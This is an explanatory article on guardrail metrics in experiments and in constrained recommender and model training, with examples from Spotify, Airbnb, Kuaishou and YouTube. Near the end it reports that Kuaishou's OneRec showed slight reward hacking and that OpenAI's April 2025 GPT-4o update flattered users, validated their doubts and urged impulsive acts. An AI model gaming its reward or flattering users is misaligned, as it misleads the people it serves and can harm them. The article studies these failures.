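Schultzberg makes an exception for the decision to abort an experiment early. If any one metric can trigger the stop, each extra metric adds another chance of a false alarm, so the correction has to cover them all.

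The cost of extra guardrails falls on good changes, which have more chances to fail. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each guardrail and the metrics are independent, it passes five with a probability of $0.8^5$, or 33%, and ten with a probability of 11%. Spotify's solution is to plan for a smaller false-negative risk on each test. If $\beta$ is the risk the company accepts for the whole decision and $G$ the number of guardrails, each test should have a power of

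$$1-\frac{\beta}{G+1}$$

The extra 1 in the denominator stands for the success metrics, which together count as one more condition to meet. The risks of failing each condition then add up to at most $\beta$, whether or not the metrics are related. Deterioration and quality tests add a small further correction.

Spotify checked the method in a simulation with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other tests, all independent, aiming for 80% power. Without any correction, the rule accepted only 26% of good changes. Dividing the false-positive risk among all the tests, as many experimenters would, raised this to 32%. With Spotify's corrections, the rule accepted 86%. This rose to 95% when the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, so the experiment used more users than it needed.

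### A worked example with five guardrails

Consider an experiment with one success metric and five guardrails, where the company wants 80% power for the decision as a whole. The accepted risk of rejecting a good change is 20%. Divided by six, this is 3.3%, so each test needs a power of 96.7%. The number of users per group is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between users and $d$ is the gain to detect or the margin. The value $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% one-sided test, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power or 1.834 for 96.7%. To get round numbers, assume that each metric's standard deviation equals its average, and that the target gain and all the margins are 1%.

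| | Power of each test | Chance of accepting a good change, if metrics are independent | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80% | 26% | 124,000 |
| Spotify's correction | 96.7% | 82% | 242,000 |

The correction increases the required sample by 96%. A team that can't get the extra users could keep the same power by raising both the target gain and every margin from 1% to 1.4%, but it would then be more likely to miss smaller improvements, and the guardrails would allow more deterioration. It could also drop some guardrails, and according to the paper, experimenters do hesitate to include metrics that require large samples. If people still consult the dropped metrics informally before the release, they are using them to decide without anyone having calculated the risk of error.

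### Setting the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends setting a margin before seeing the data, based on the smallest difference that matters in practice. In real systems, the choice of margin also depends on how much data the company can collect.

Airbnb reviews an experiment if a metric falls by more than a threshold $t$. According to InfoQ, the standard error must also be below a set fraction of $t$, for example 0.8. These settings are much looser than a non-inferiority test with margin $t$. At a standard error of $0.8t$, a change whose true loss equals $t$ passes half the time, and one that loses $2t$ passes about 11% of the time. A non-inferiority test with 80% power would need a standard error of about $0.4t$, which requires about four times as many users. Airbnb accepts more errors in return for faster experiments, although a separate rule flags any statistically significant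 fall in sensitive metrics such as revenue.

The threshold $t$ also depends on the share of Airbnb's users in the experiment. An experiment with a small share would take longer to reach the same precision, so Airbnb can give it a higher $t$. This keeps experiments about equally long but allows a larger loss per user in the smaller ones.

*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* gives exact limits for new minimum prices in advertising auctions. A new pricing rule must keep at least 98% of the ads sold, both overall and on the worst day, and 97% of the clicks. For conversions, such as purchases after a click, the limit is only 90%, because they are rare. The week of data used to choose the rule contained 8,729 clicks but only 391 conversions, so a 3% loss would have been about 12 conversions. The rule must also keep at least 97% of a score that combines clicks and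 conversions. This is slightly stricter than the 90% limit, because losing 10% of conversions would lower the score by just over 3% even if no clicks were lost.

The best pricing rule passed every guardrail and raised revenue by 47.7% in a replay of past auctions. The paper still recommends a live experiment before launch, because the replay assumed that advertisers would keep bidding as before. A precise margin is of little use if the launch changes how they bid.

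### How small losses add up

A margin limits the loss from one launch, but each launch becomes the baseline for the next experiment, so the permitted losses compound. If twenty launches each reduce a metric by 1%, the metric ends at $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, of its starting level.

A properly designed non-inferiority test makes this sequence very unlikely, because a true loss of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing a 1% margin. But in the example with 242,000 users per group, a change that truly loses 0.5% passes that guardrail 54% of the time, and twenty such launches would leave the metric at about 90% of its starting level. The inferiority test would catch only some of these changes. In practice, some launches also improve the metric, which offsets part of the loss. Steady decline is most likely when many teams pursue a success metric and the changes that raise it tend to lower the guardrail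 metric.

A company can measure the total by keeping a small random group of users on an old version for several months while everyone else receives each launch. Comparing this long-term holdout group with the other users shows the combined effect of all the changes. The total is larger than any single loss, so detecting it takes fewer users. Under the assumptions of the worked example, an experimenter needs about 124,000 users per group to detect a 1% loss with 80% power, but only about 5,000 to detect a 5% loss. The holdout can't show which launch caused the damage, and its users miss the improvements.

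Another remedy is to limit the total loss for the year and divide that limit among the launches. A 5% limit over twenty launches allows a loss of about 0.26% per launch, and testing against that margin takes about 15 times as many users as testing against a 1% margin. Companies can also release fewer changes that bring no clear benefit. GrowthBook, which sells software for experiments, reports that Ronny Kohavi, the lead author of the Bing studies, advises against shipping changes with flat results. Spotify's rule is consistent with that advice because it requires a significant gain on at least one success metric.

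The same problem arises when a company trains models repeatedly. The constraint in the first section compares the policy with a fixed model $\pi_0$, so the margin covers all the updates in one training run. If the company releases each trained model and uses it as $\pi_0$ in the next run, every run gets a new margin.

### AI agents that propose changes and read the results

AI agents make launches more frequent. In a three-week test of *AgentX* at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, three automated workers proposed changes, wrote the code and analyzed the experiments. They produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review. AgentX ran live experiments on 100 of these, and 10 qualified for full release. At that pace, a company could reach twenty launches in six weeks.

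After each experiment, AgentX recommends keeping the change, discarding it or extending the test. To be kept, a change must produce a significant gain of a minimum size and cause no unacceptable harm elsewhere. AgentX automatically blocks a change only if the harm is severe, and reviewers can approve one that causes moderate harm if its benefit is large enough. AgentX also combines several business goals into one score of long-term value, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another, whereas Spotify requires a change to pass every guardrail separately. These rules prevent noise in a single metric from stopping a good change, but they also remove the fixed minimum for each metric.

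With so many experiments, some of the apparent gains will be due to chance. Schultzberg cites an estimate that about 70% of the effects companies test are zero. If that held for AgentX and it used a 5% significance level, three or four of its 100 experiments would have shown a false gain, compared with 10 launchable results in total. The required minimum gain would remove some of these false gains. Extending tests could add more if AgentX doesn't correct for the extra look at the data.

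A second system at Kuaishou also uses results from one experiment to design the next. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports five successive strategies for increasing sales through video recommendations. Each round used 10% of live traffic and took one or two days. The guardrails were watch time, sales in live streams, and total sales and orders across the platform.

| Strategy | Target sales | Watch time | Live-stream sales | Platform sales | Platform orders |
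|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | +2.68% | −0.09% | −0.64% | +0.40% | +0.03% |
| Agent 1 | +1.12% | −0.07% | −1.25% | −0.36% | +0.05% |
| Agent 2 | +2.57% | −0.03% | −1.14% | −0.12% | −0.09% |
| Agent 3 | +2.90% | +0.09% | −0.11% | +0.64% | +0.18% |
| Agent 4 | +3.25% | +0.02% | +0.29% | +0.31% | +0.03% |
| Agent 5 | +4.83% | +0.08% | +0.81% | +0.19% | +0.29% |

The agent ran five rounds in 8 days, while the experts ran ten in 14. Its last strategy produced more sales than theirs and had a positive measured effect on every guardrail. However, all the guardrail intervals include zero, so none of the strategies showed significant harm, not even the first two. With a 1% margin on live-stream sales, the first three would have failed, because their intervals extend to losses of 2.6%, 2.5% and 1.6%. The fourth and fifth would have passed, with worst cases of 0.8% and 0.4%. The final strategy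 would have passed a 0.5% margin on every guardrail, which is good evidence that it did little harm during the test. An experiment of two days or less can't show whether the gains or the safety would last.

A/B Agent scores each strategy by adding up its gains and subtracting a penalty for any guardrail that falls:

$$U=\sum_{j\in\text{goals}} w_j\,\rho_j\,\Delta_j\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k\in\text{guardrails}} w_k\max(0,\,-\rho_k\,\Delta_k)$$

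Here $\Delta$ is the measured change, $w$ the importance of the metric and $\rho$ a number between 0 and 1 that expresses confidence in the measurement. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm counts. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it doesn't rise when a strategy crosses a limit. Uncertainty also reduces the penalty for harm, so a measured loss of 1.2% counts as only 0.6% if $\rho$ is 0.5. In a non-inferiority test, by contrast, a less precise measurement makes it harder for the change to pass.

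### Choosing the best of many variants

An agent that picks the best of many variants tends to pick one whose results were lucky. Suppose five strategies are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, close to that of A/B Agent's last strategy if its interval is a 95% interval. The best of the five results would overstate the true gain by about 1.4 points on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A/B Agent improved its strategies from round to round, so its progress isn't necessarily due to luck, but a new experiment on the final strategy would give a fairer estimate of the gain.

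Choosing among variants affects guardrails in the same way. Spotify doesn't have to correct the false-positive rate because a change must pass every guardrail. But when many variants are tested, only one of them has to pass for a release. If twenty variants all do slightly too much harm and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Training a model searches through far more than twenty variants, which is one reason to check the finished model on data not used in training.

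### ESGUARD and users who affect one another

Another difficulty arises when a change for some users affects others. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that pays drivers extra to work in certain zones of a city. The payments attract drivers from neighboring zones, where passengers then wait longer. A zone without payments is a poor comparison because the experiment has changed it too.

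Their method, called ESGUARD, chooses which zones should receive the payments. The guardrail is the total number of trips in the zones with the longest waits, and this total may fall by no more than a tolerance $s$. The company first assigns payments to zones at random in many short rounds. ESGUARD uses half of the data from these rounds to propose 8 to 16 plans and the other half to test them.

To predict the effect of a plan, it needs to know how each guarded zone fares when a given share of its neighbors receive payments. Even after six months of simulated rounds, the data contained the exact combinations needed for only 17% to 19% of plans. ESGUARD fills the gaps by fitting lines through results with similar shares of paid neighbors. This introduces an error that more rounds of the same kind may not remove quickly, so it calculates how large that error could be. The lower bound on the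 guardrail effect of plan $a$ is

$$\ell(a)=\tilde G(a)-b(a)-c\,v(a)$$

where $\tilde G(a)$ is the estimated change in trips, $b(a)$ the largest error from filling the gaps and $v(a)$ the standard error. The method sets $c$ high enough for the bounds on all the plans to hold together with about 95% probability, which guards against the winner's curse. A plan passes if $\ell(a)\ge -s$. ESGUARD then picks the passing plan with the most extra trips overall, or keeps the current system if no passing plan shows a gain.

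Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulator based on 3.1 million trips in New York City, with invented effects for the payments. They focused on a case where only the underserved zones lost trips, so that the most profitable plan could be unsafe. A rule that used only the estimates chose a plan that broke the guardrail 16% of the time. Allowing for chance across all the plans together reduced this to 0.7%, and adding the bound $b(a)$ reduced it to 0.06%, or 2 of 3,571 choices.

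ESGUARD was safer than the rule that used only estimates, but its average gain was smaller, at 176 trips per half hour compared with 307. It kept the current system in about a quarter of the simulations with six months of data, and in 76% with one month.

The protection also depends on knowing which zones affect which others. ESGUARD assumes that payments affect only neighboring zones. When Kim and colleagues made the effects follow the flow of trips instead, 56% of the plans it chose broke the guardrail. An optional check for effects the method had missed reduced this only to 40%. When effects faded gradually with distance, the same check eliminated all the unsafe choices, mostly by selecting no plan.

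## YouTube and Kuaishou: video ranking tuned under constraints

ESGUARD applies its guardrail once, when a company chooses among finished plans. YouTube and Kuaishou have built guardrails into the systems that select each viewer's next video.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a large video recommender works. The recommender first picks a short list of candidates from the whole catalog. Models then predict how the viewer would respond to each candidate, including the chance of a click and the likely watch time. As at Meta, a ranking formula combines these predictions into one score, often a weighted sum. The weights determine how much a like counts relative to a minute of watching, so they are a natural place to apply a guardrail.

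### Why fixed weights drift

A weight gives the intended balance only with the models it was tuned for. If a retrained model's predictions for likes are half as high as before, the same weight gives likes half as much influence. Wu and colleagues often had to search for new weights after routine changes, such as adding an input to a model. One change in model design moved a secondary objective by 13.15%. After YouTube began updating the weights automatically, the same change moved it by 1.46%.

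YouTube's system maximizes viewers' long-term satisfaction while keeping each secondary objective above a floor. To collect unbiased data, it occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list. It then picks weights so that the ranking score's correlation with each secondary objective on those random videos meets a minimum. This keeps the score roughly in line with likes, for example, but doesn't directly limit how many likes YouTube loses.

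Wu and colleagues also found that a metric can improve on one page while the platform as a whole gets worse. Their score compares a viewer's expected future satisfaction after clicking a video with that expected after leaving the page, since people who leave may find something better elsewhere on YouTube. When they removed the estimate for leaving, satisfaction from that page's recommendations rose by 0.2%, but the main satisfaction metric fell by 0.46%.

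### Automated Constraint Targeting

A later YouTube system estimates each guardrail metric itself. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, call the method Automated Constraint Targeting. It adds one adjustable weight to the ranking formula for each guardrail metric and solves

$$\min_{W}\;\|W\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad S_i(W)\ge\epsilon_i\quad\text{for every } i=1,\dots,n$$

Here $W$ is the list of weights, $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of their squares, $S_i(W)$ is the level of guardrail metric $i$ under those weights, and $\epsilon_i$ is its floor. When all the weights are zero, the ranking uses only the original score, which is already designed for the success metric. Choosing the smallest weights that meet every floor therefore keeps the ranking as close as possible to that score.

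ACT can't try every set of weights on live viewers, so it needs an offline estimate of $S_i(W)$. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube picks two candidates at random and shows them in prominent positions. Ordinary logs contain only videos that the current ranking favored, so they are a poor guide to how viewers would respond to others. Shuffling the whole page would also give unbiased data, but it would degrade the viewers' experience more.

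ACT then scores both videos in each pair using a possible set of weights, and estimates the guardrail metric by averaging it over the higher-scoring videos. This requires a value of the metric for each video. If the metric is the share of views that lead to a like, the value for one video is whether the viewer liked it.

In this invented example, the guardrail requires viewers to have liked at least 50% of the winners. Each score is the original score plus $w$ times the predicted chance of a like.

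| Pair | Score of A | Score of B | Viewer liked | Winner at w = 0 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.8 | w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 + 0.10w | 0.70 + 0.30w | B | A | A | B | B |
| 2 | 0.60 + 0.20w | 0.50 + 0.10w | A | A | A | A | A |
| 3 | 0.90 + 0.10w | 0.60 + 0.40w | B | A | A | A | B |
| 4 | 0.70 + 0.20w | 0.40 + 0.30w | neither | A | A | A | A |
| Liked winners | | | | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

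ACT chooses 0.8, the smallest weight in the table that meets the floor. A weight of 1.2 would bring more likes, but it would also replace video A in the third pair, even though A has a much higher original score. If a new model already reached 50% without extra weight, ACT would set the weight to zero.

The number of weight combinations grows quickly with the number of guardrails. Ten possible values for each of four weights make 10,000 combinations, while tuning the weights one at a time takes only 40 trials. The general method searches small groups of related weights together, but YouTube tunes them one by one, which Chang and colleagues justify by the low correlation between its guardrail metrics. In one check, they reversed the order of two metrics and got the same weight for the first. But the published algorithm checks only the guardrails it is currently tuning, so a later weight could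 still push an earlier metric below its floor.

YouTube repeats the process regularly, for example every day, because models and viewers change. It also calculates separate weights for each version in an A/B test, so that a new version can't look better just because it lets a guardrail metric fall further.

### What ACT achieved in live tests

To test ACT, Chang and colleagues altered the ranking model in ways they expected to lower two guardrail metrics. The first metric, a property of the videos, fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with ACT (95% confidence interval 2.18% to 2.32%). ACT offset about five-sixths of the fall, but the remaining loss was still larger than the change of about 0.8% that a routine retraining causes. By the standards of the previous section, the altered model would fail a non-inferiority test with a 2% margin.

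YouTube still needs an A/B test as a launch gate, probably in part because the offline estimate is imperfect. Across 100 past A/B tests, the estimate had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual change in the first metric, so it accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. Choosing between two random videos is also much simpler than ranking a full list. A set of weights can therefore meet the floor in the offline data but miss it with real viewers.

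The second metric concerns how YouTube ranks different video formats. Chang and colleagues say the altered model lowers this metric, but with a fixed weight it rose by 0.39%. With ACT the change was 0.03%, too small to distinguish from zero. They don't explain the rise, so this is a weak test of whether ACT can prevent a loss.

The result does fit how ACT chooses weights. When a metric is above its floor, ACT can reduce that metric's weight, which brings the metric back down. ACT can therefore undo an improvement in a guardrail metric as well as a loss. A company that wants to keep the improvement has to raise the floor.

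ACT adjusts only a few weights and leaves the prediction models unchanged. This limits overoptimization, because a single weight per guardrail offers few ways to raise an estimate without improving the real metric. Kuaishou has gone further and trained the ranking policy itself.

### Kuaishou's constrained Markov decision process

In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) model a visit to Kuaishou as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation for the next. The state is what the system knows about the viewer and the candidate videos, the action is the video it recommends, and the rewards are the viewer's responses. This cycle repeats until the viewer leaves the app.

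A constrained Markov decision process adds floors for some of the rewards, as in the constrained problem in the first section:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[V_1^{\pi}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[V_i^{\pi}]\ge C_i\quad\text{for } i=2,\dots,m$$

$V_1$ is the total watch time that the policy $\pi$ is expected to produce during the visit. The other $V_i$ are expected totals for responses such as likes, follows and shares, and $C_i$ is the minimum allowed for each. A discount factor gives later rewards less weight. At 0.95 per video, a minute watched ten videos from now counts as about 0.6 minutes.

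Kuaishou uses an actor-critic method, which trains two models together. The actor is the policy that chooses videos, and the critic predicts the total reward that will follow. Training makes a choice more likely if its outcome was better than the critic predicted.

### Why Kuaishou avoided plain Lagrangian training

Cai and colleagues give two reasons against the simplest approach, which is to add all the rewards together, each with its own Lagrange multiplier, and train one critic on the sum. The first is that every view produces some watch time while most other responses are rare, so the critic mostly learns to predict watch time. In KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou, viewers liked 1.61% of videos and commented on 0.24%.

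A single critic also has to use the same discount factor for both watch time and interactions. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, an earlier version of the work, Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) report that 0.95 worked best for watch time and zero for interactions. Separate critics can each have their own discount factor. They also predicted watch time and interactions slightly better than a single critic when every critic used 0.95.

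The second reason is that good multipliers are slow to find. Each combination requires a long training run, and every added constraint multiplies the number of combinations. An adaptive multiplier would avoid that search, but adjusting it up or down requires a definite floor. The 2022 version kept its multiplier fixed because the engineers found the right floor hard to specify.

The published comparisons don't show that an adaptive multiplier would have failed. The 2023 paper labels its live baseline RCPO, a method that adapts its multiplier, but the baseline's results are identical to those reported for a fixed weighted sum in the 2022 version.

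### The two stages

In stage one, Kuaishou trains a separate policy for each user response it wants to protect, such as likes or shares. In stage two, it trains the main policy for watch time while keeping it close to all of these policies, as measured by KL divergence. The KL penalty used for chatbots is similar, but it keeps the model close to a copy of the current system, while Kuaishou's reference models are policies each trained on one guardrail.

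The best policy for stage two is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\prod_{i=2}^{m}\pi_i(a\mid s)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)}{\Lambda}\Big),\qquad \Lambda=\sum_{j=2}^{m}\lambda_j$$

where $\pi_i$ is the specialist for response $i$, $\lambda_i$ its multiplier and $A(s,a)$ the watch time that video $a$ should add compared with what the critic expects in state $s$. The first part blends the specialists' choices, and the second favors videos that increase watch time.

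Suppose the candidates are a comedy clip and a recipe. The specialist in likes would choose the recipe 20% of the time, and the specialist in shares would choose it 60% of the time. With equal multipliers, their blend chooses it 38% of the time. Watch time has more influence on the main policy when the multipliers are smaller. If the recipe's watch-time advantage is one unit higher than the clip's, the main policy chooses the recipe 44% of the time when the multipliers add up to 4, 62% when they add up to 1, and 97% when they add up to 0.25.

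Cai and colleagues give every specialist the same multiplier and set it before training. The floors $C_i$ appear in the original problem but not in the training updates, and nothing adjusts the multipliers if comments fall below their floor. The method therefore pulls the main policy toward policies that get more likes or shares, but doesn't enforce a limit on how many the platform can lose.

In offline tests, results for interactions were worse when the constraint's multiplier was very small. They were also worse when it was too large, apparently because a strong constraint interfered with learning.

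### Kuaishou's offline and live results

For the offline test, Cai and colleagues used KuaiRand data on the 150 most viewed videos. To estimate how each policy would have performed, they gave more weight to recorded choices that the policy would also have made. The table shows the change compared with a policy that imitates the recorded recommendations. The second row combines separate critics in a weighted sum, and the third uses a method meant to balance all the goals without giving priority to watch time.

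| Method | Watch time | Clicks | Likes | Comments | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one critic | +1.70% | +3.23% | +12.57% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
| Weighted sum, separate critics | +1.14% | +3.41% | +11.04% | +5.83% | −8.49% |
| Balance without a main goal | −7.4% | +1.87% | −4.85% | +5.22% | −56.96% |
| Two-stage method | +2.23% | +4.35% | +18.80% | +15.6% | −18.83% |

The results for dislikes show why rare signals need their own critics. Viewers disliked only about one video in 2,000. With a single critic, the policy increased watch time but also increased dislikes by 28.1%. The two-stage method improved all five measures.

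The live results were less favorable. Kuaishou trained the policies for a few days, then froze them and compared them with its existing ranking model for one day. This test protected shares, downloads and comments, but not likes or follows.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Stage one only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
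| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method beat the weighted sum on every measure, but comments still fell by 0.619%. Cai and colleagues consider changes of about 1% in interactions statistically significant, so the fall may be due to chance. By the same standard, the test can't rule out a loss of more than 1%, so the method would fail a non-inferiority test with a 1% margin.

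Cai and colleagues attribute the drop in comments to a natural tradeoff with watch time, but the design of the reward may also have contributed. The live system treated shares, downloads and comments as the same kind of interaction and trained one specialist for all three. A policy could therefore make up for lost comments with shares, which appears to have happened. A company that cares about comments in particular needs a separate constraint for them.

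### Retention as a delayed reward

Watch time and shares are only signs that viewers may come back. In another project from 2023, Kuaishou trained its ranking directly on return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* describes a policy that sets the weights on eight predicted responses each time a viewer requests more videos. The system then shows the six videos with the highest scores. The policy is trained to minimize the time between the end of one visit and the start of the next.

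This reward arrives late and applies to the whole visit, so discounting it at every request would give early choices almost no credit. With a factor of 0.95 per request, the first of 50 requests would get only 8% as much credit as the last. Kuaishou therefore applies no discount within a visit and a factor of 0.95 between visits, so every request in a visit gets full credit for the result.

Some people return quickly whatever they watch, so the system divides the actual return time by an estimate of the expected one. It first predicts the chance $p$ that the viewer will return within a time $T_\beta$; 60% of visits are followed by a return within that time. Its estimate of the return time, a low one, is $(1-p)\,T_\beta$. For example, suppose $T_\beta$ is 20 hours and two viewers both return after 10 hours. A frequent viewer with a 75% chance of returning within 20 hours has an estimate of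 5 hours, so the ratio is 2. An occasional viewer with a 20% chance has an estimate of 16 hours and a ratio of about 0.6. A lower ratio is better, so returning after 10 hours is a poor result for the frequent viewer and a good one for the occasional viewer. Kuaishou also caps the ratio at 3 and trains separate policies for very active and less active users.

To provide feedback sooner, the system also rewards watch time and interactions during the visit and gives a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. A separate critic handles these rewards so that they don't distort the estimates of return time. They still influence the policy, which gives both critics equal weight.

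In a live test against an automatic search for good weights, people opened the app 0.45% more often after about 100 days. Next-day retention rose by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. Kuaishou counts a 0.01% change in retention as significant, which is possible only with very many users. The gains grew slowly until day 80 and then sharply, so a two-week test would have missed most of them.

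The paper uses retention as its success metric and doesn't report any guardrail that the policy had to protect. Facebook's experience with sessions suggests that one would be useful, because people can return more often to an app they struggle to put down.

### Quicker substitutes for retention

Kuaishou has since applied a similar idea to video search. Search provides less feedback than the main feed, with about a tenth as many clicks, long views and likes. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, therefore combine next-day return with two faster signals: whether the user immediately searches again in different words, and how long it takes until the next search. The reward is

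$$r=(1-\text{reworded})\times\Big[0.5\,e^{-g/T}+0.5\times\text{returned next day}\Big]$$

where $g$ is the time to the next search relative to that user's normal gap and $T$ sets how quickly the reward declines. Both "reworded" and "returned next day" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. A new search soon afterward usually raises the reward, but a reworded search reduces it to zero. This guards against the problem in the Bing bug, where poor results led people to search more.

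The system also has two kinds of guardrail. The first subtracts 2 from the policy's reward if any of the top results has a relevance score below a set threshold. Since the satisfaction reward can't exceed 1, an irrelevant result is hard to make up for. The second keeps the weights on the predicted responses within fixed ranges. These are hard limits on how the system ranks videos, not on how users respond.

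In a two-month test on 10% of search traffic, reworded searches fell by 0.319%, watch time rose by 0.611%, and the gain in retention grew over time. The long test matters because the signals could have improved without more people coming back. Signals that work for one company may fail at another. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), from Pinterest, notes that saves and downloads are especially informative on Pinterest because people often come for visual inspiration.

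### Limits in newer recommenders

OneRec, a newer Kuaishou system, generates recommendations with one model instead of a series of separate stages. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it initially showed more videos from viral content farms, which mostly reuse and cut up other people's material. Kuaishou set a maximum share for these videos and reduced their reward whenever the share exceeded it. Exposure of these videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app remained stable. Unlike the pull in the two-stage method, this penalty applies only above a set limit, but its strength is fixed, so it doesn't grow if the share stays too high.

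OneRec also showed signs of overoptimization. In one experiment, engineers generated training examples with the current model instead of the earlier pretrained one. The predicted chance that people would watch a recommended video rose by 5.61%, but time in the app rose by only 0.04%. The report describes this as slight reward hacking, meaning the model exploited flaws in the reward.

The next version, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), trains on actual viewing without a reward model. A video earns a positive reward if the viewer watched it for unusually long compared with videos of similar length, and a negative one if the viewer disliked it. The effect on comments depended on the training data. Comments fell by about 5% when Kuaishou trained only on recommendations from its old system, but rose by 6.4% in the main app and 5.1% in Kuaishou Lite, its lighter version, when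 the data included OneRec's own recommendations. The reward was the same both times, so a metric that held steady or improved in one training run could still fall in another.

A larger problem appeared when Kuaishou sent all of a test group's requests to the new model. People used the app more, and comments rose by 29% in the main app and 17% in the lighter one, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. The report calls this a critical challenge for future development. Kuaishou measured views of new videos but had not constrained them during training.

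Other recent recommenders use penalties closer to the theory. *LWGR* (2026) has a true adaptive multiplier, meant to keep the new policy from becoming worse than a reference model. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) penalizes the square of each violation, so doubling a violation quadruples its penalty. Very small violations get almost no penalty, which makes them likely if they improve the main business metric.

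### Which guardrails ranking can enforce

Ranking can enforce a guardrail most reliably when each video has its own value on the metric and the platform learns that value quickly. The platform knows whether a video is new or comes from a content farm before anyone watches it, so views of new videos would have been among the easiest things for Kuaishou to constrain. Likes and shares also work because they follow soon after a view, although the platform needs to check its predictions against what viewers do.

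Rare responses take much more data to measure. If viewers comment on 0.24% of videos, 10,000 views produce about 24 comments, and a 1% drop in comments is about a quarter of a comment. A company can estimate such a drop over millions of views, but an individual video provides very little signal for training.

Retention is even harder to use as a constraint. Kuaishou could train on return visits by spreading credit over all the videos in a visit, but a floor on retention would then depend on a critic's estimate. Real effects are also small, and *ConAlign* (2026), another Kuaishou project, notes that most changes to a mature recommender have little or no positive effect on long-term engagement. A company can use quick signals during training, then check retention in a long A/B test before release.

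A guardrail for harms that build up over many videos, like the run of dieting tips in the Meta case, would have to measure the whole sequence.

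## OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update: a guardrail that was missing

Kuaishou was measuring the views of new videos when they collapsed, but it hadn't set a limit on the loss. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Unlike Kuaishou, OpenAI had no measure of the problem in the tests it used for launch decisions.

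### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's engineers usually test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. For the April update they changed how the model used feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and newer data. They also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to their existing signals, which covered qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.

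Before launch, the new model did well in offline tests of skills such as math and coding, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good response from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. The model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. Willison compares the old and new wording in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. The new prompt included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday, April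 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation that week and a much fuller one on May 2.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

In its short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The May 2 post is more cautious about the cause. OpenAI knew that it had added the thumbs reward, that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic, and that no launch test had tracked sycophancy. It only believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably added to the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

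Neither post describes retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct way to measure its effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times article for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They write that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on conversations that users had liked, but they don't describe the tests behind that conclusion.

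The explanation is plausible, because adding one reward signal can weaken another without anyone touching it. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a reference model flatters the user in 10% of its answers to some prompt. The primary signal scores a flattering answer 2 points below a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 3 points above. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1$, the formula from the first section gives these results:

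| Thumbs signal's share of the total reward | Flattering answer's advantage | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 points | 1.5% |
| 20% | −1 point | 4% |
| 40% | 0 points | 10% |
| 60% | +1 point | 23% |

The primary signal penalizes flattery as much in the last row as in the first, but it makes up a smaller part of the total reward. The table also shows how two changes can pass separate tests and still do harm together. If each one shifts 20% of the reward to user approval, either alone raises flattery from 1.5% to 4%, which a team could easily overlook, but both together raise it to 10%.

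### Why the A/B test gave no warning

OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings are the same signal that the company had just added to training, and the side-by-side choices also measure what users like.

Training on thumbs ratings can go wrong in two ways. It can overoptimize the reward model, which an A/B test would catch because users' real ratings would fail to rise. Or users may really like answers that are bad for them, in which case ratings rise in the A/B test too and the harm is mistaken for an improvement. The April update seems to have failed in the second way, so a larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

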